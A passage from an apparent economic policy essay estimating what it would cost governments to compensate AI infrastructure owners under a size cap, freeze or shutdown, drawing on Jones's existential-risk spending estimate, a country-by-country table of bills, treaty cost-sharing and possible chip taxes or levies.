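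The last row of the table refers to an estimate by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million that US policymakers typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most scenarios, his model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or over $310 billion for the United States, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Gilson (2026), an account of the work for Stanford's business school, reports that optimal spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, or about $2.5 trillion a year, across 10 million simulations. The optimal amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or spending could not reduce it.

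Jones's reasoning also gives a break-even point. Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans, so the highest shutdown bill would be worth paying if the shutdown lowered the risk of everyone dying by about 0.04 percentage points. Even if the United States bore the full $7.8 trillion that a shutdown might strand, the break-even reduction would be only 0.23 points.

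Those thresholds are low, but paying owners does not by itself make anyone safer. The payment counts toward Jones's figure only if governments could not get the limit without it. Jones is also estimating what to spend on the most useful ways of reducing risk, so a critic could accept his numbers and still prefer safety research. But compensation transfers money, while research uses up labor and equipment, so a dollar of compensation costs society less than a dollar of research.

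### Which countries would pay

Most of the bill would fall on the United States. It accounted for 75% of world spending on AI infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to the research firm IDC, which EMSNow's *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* quotes. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If each government pays for the equipment on its own territory, and Washington pays for the growth value of Nvidia and the two labs, the highest bills divide as follows (in billions of dollars):

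| | Size cap | Freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 125 | 506 | 1,168 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 61 |
| Other countries | 12 | 77 | 242 |

China's share is probably too low, since Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips. The shares also use different measures, with the American one based on where the money was spent and the Chinese one on who owns the chips. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and a small country that hosts a large foreign campus could owe far more than the size of its own AI industry would suggest.

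There seems to be no published proposal for a fund to compensate AI owners. The nearest model for sharing costs among countries is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Members would share only the cost of running the treaty's agency, through contributions based on the United Nations scale. On that scale, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. If a compensation fund used the same scale, China would pay about $120 billion toward the highest bill for a freeze, six times what its own owners would claim. Most of that money would go to American companies, so China would have little reason to agree.

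A tax on chips could also fund compensation, though Jones has suggested one to fund safety research. Nvidia sells data center equipment at a rate of $430 billion a year. If a size cap left those sales unchanged, a 10% tax would raise $43 billion a year and cover the highest bill for the cap in a little over three years. Under a freeze, customers would buy only replacements, perhaps $107 billion a year, and the same tax would take 56 years to cover the highest bill for the freeze.

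The hyperscalers could afford a levy, because a freeze would end most of their investment. In the first nine months of 2026 the four largest invested $496.7 billion, almost as much as the $498 billion in cash their operations brought in, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. But the five largest hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so they would also receive most of the payments for hardware. Most of a levy on them would therefore return to them, and the rest would go to neoclouds, lenders and the labs.
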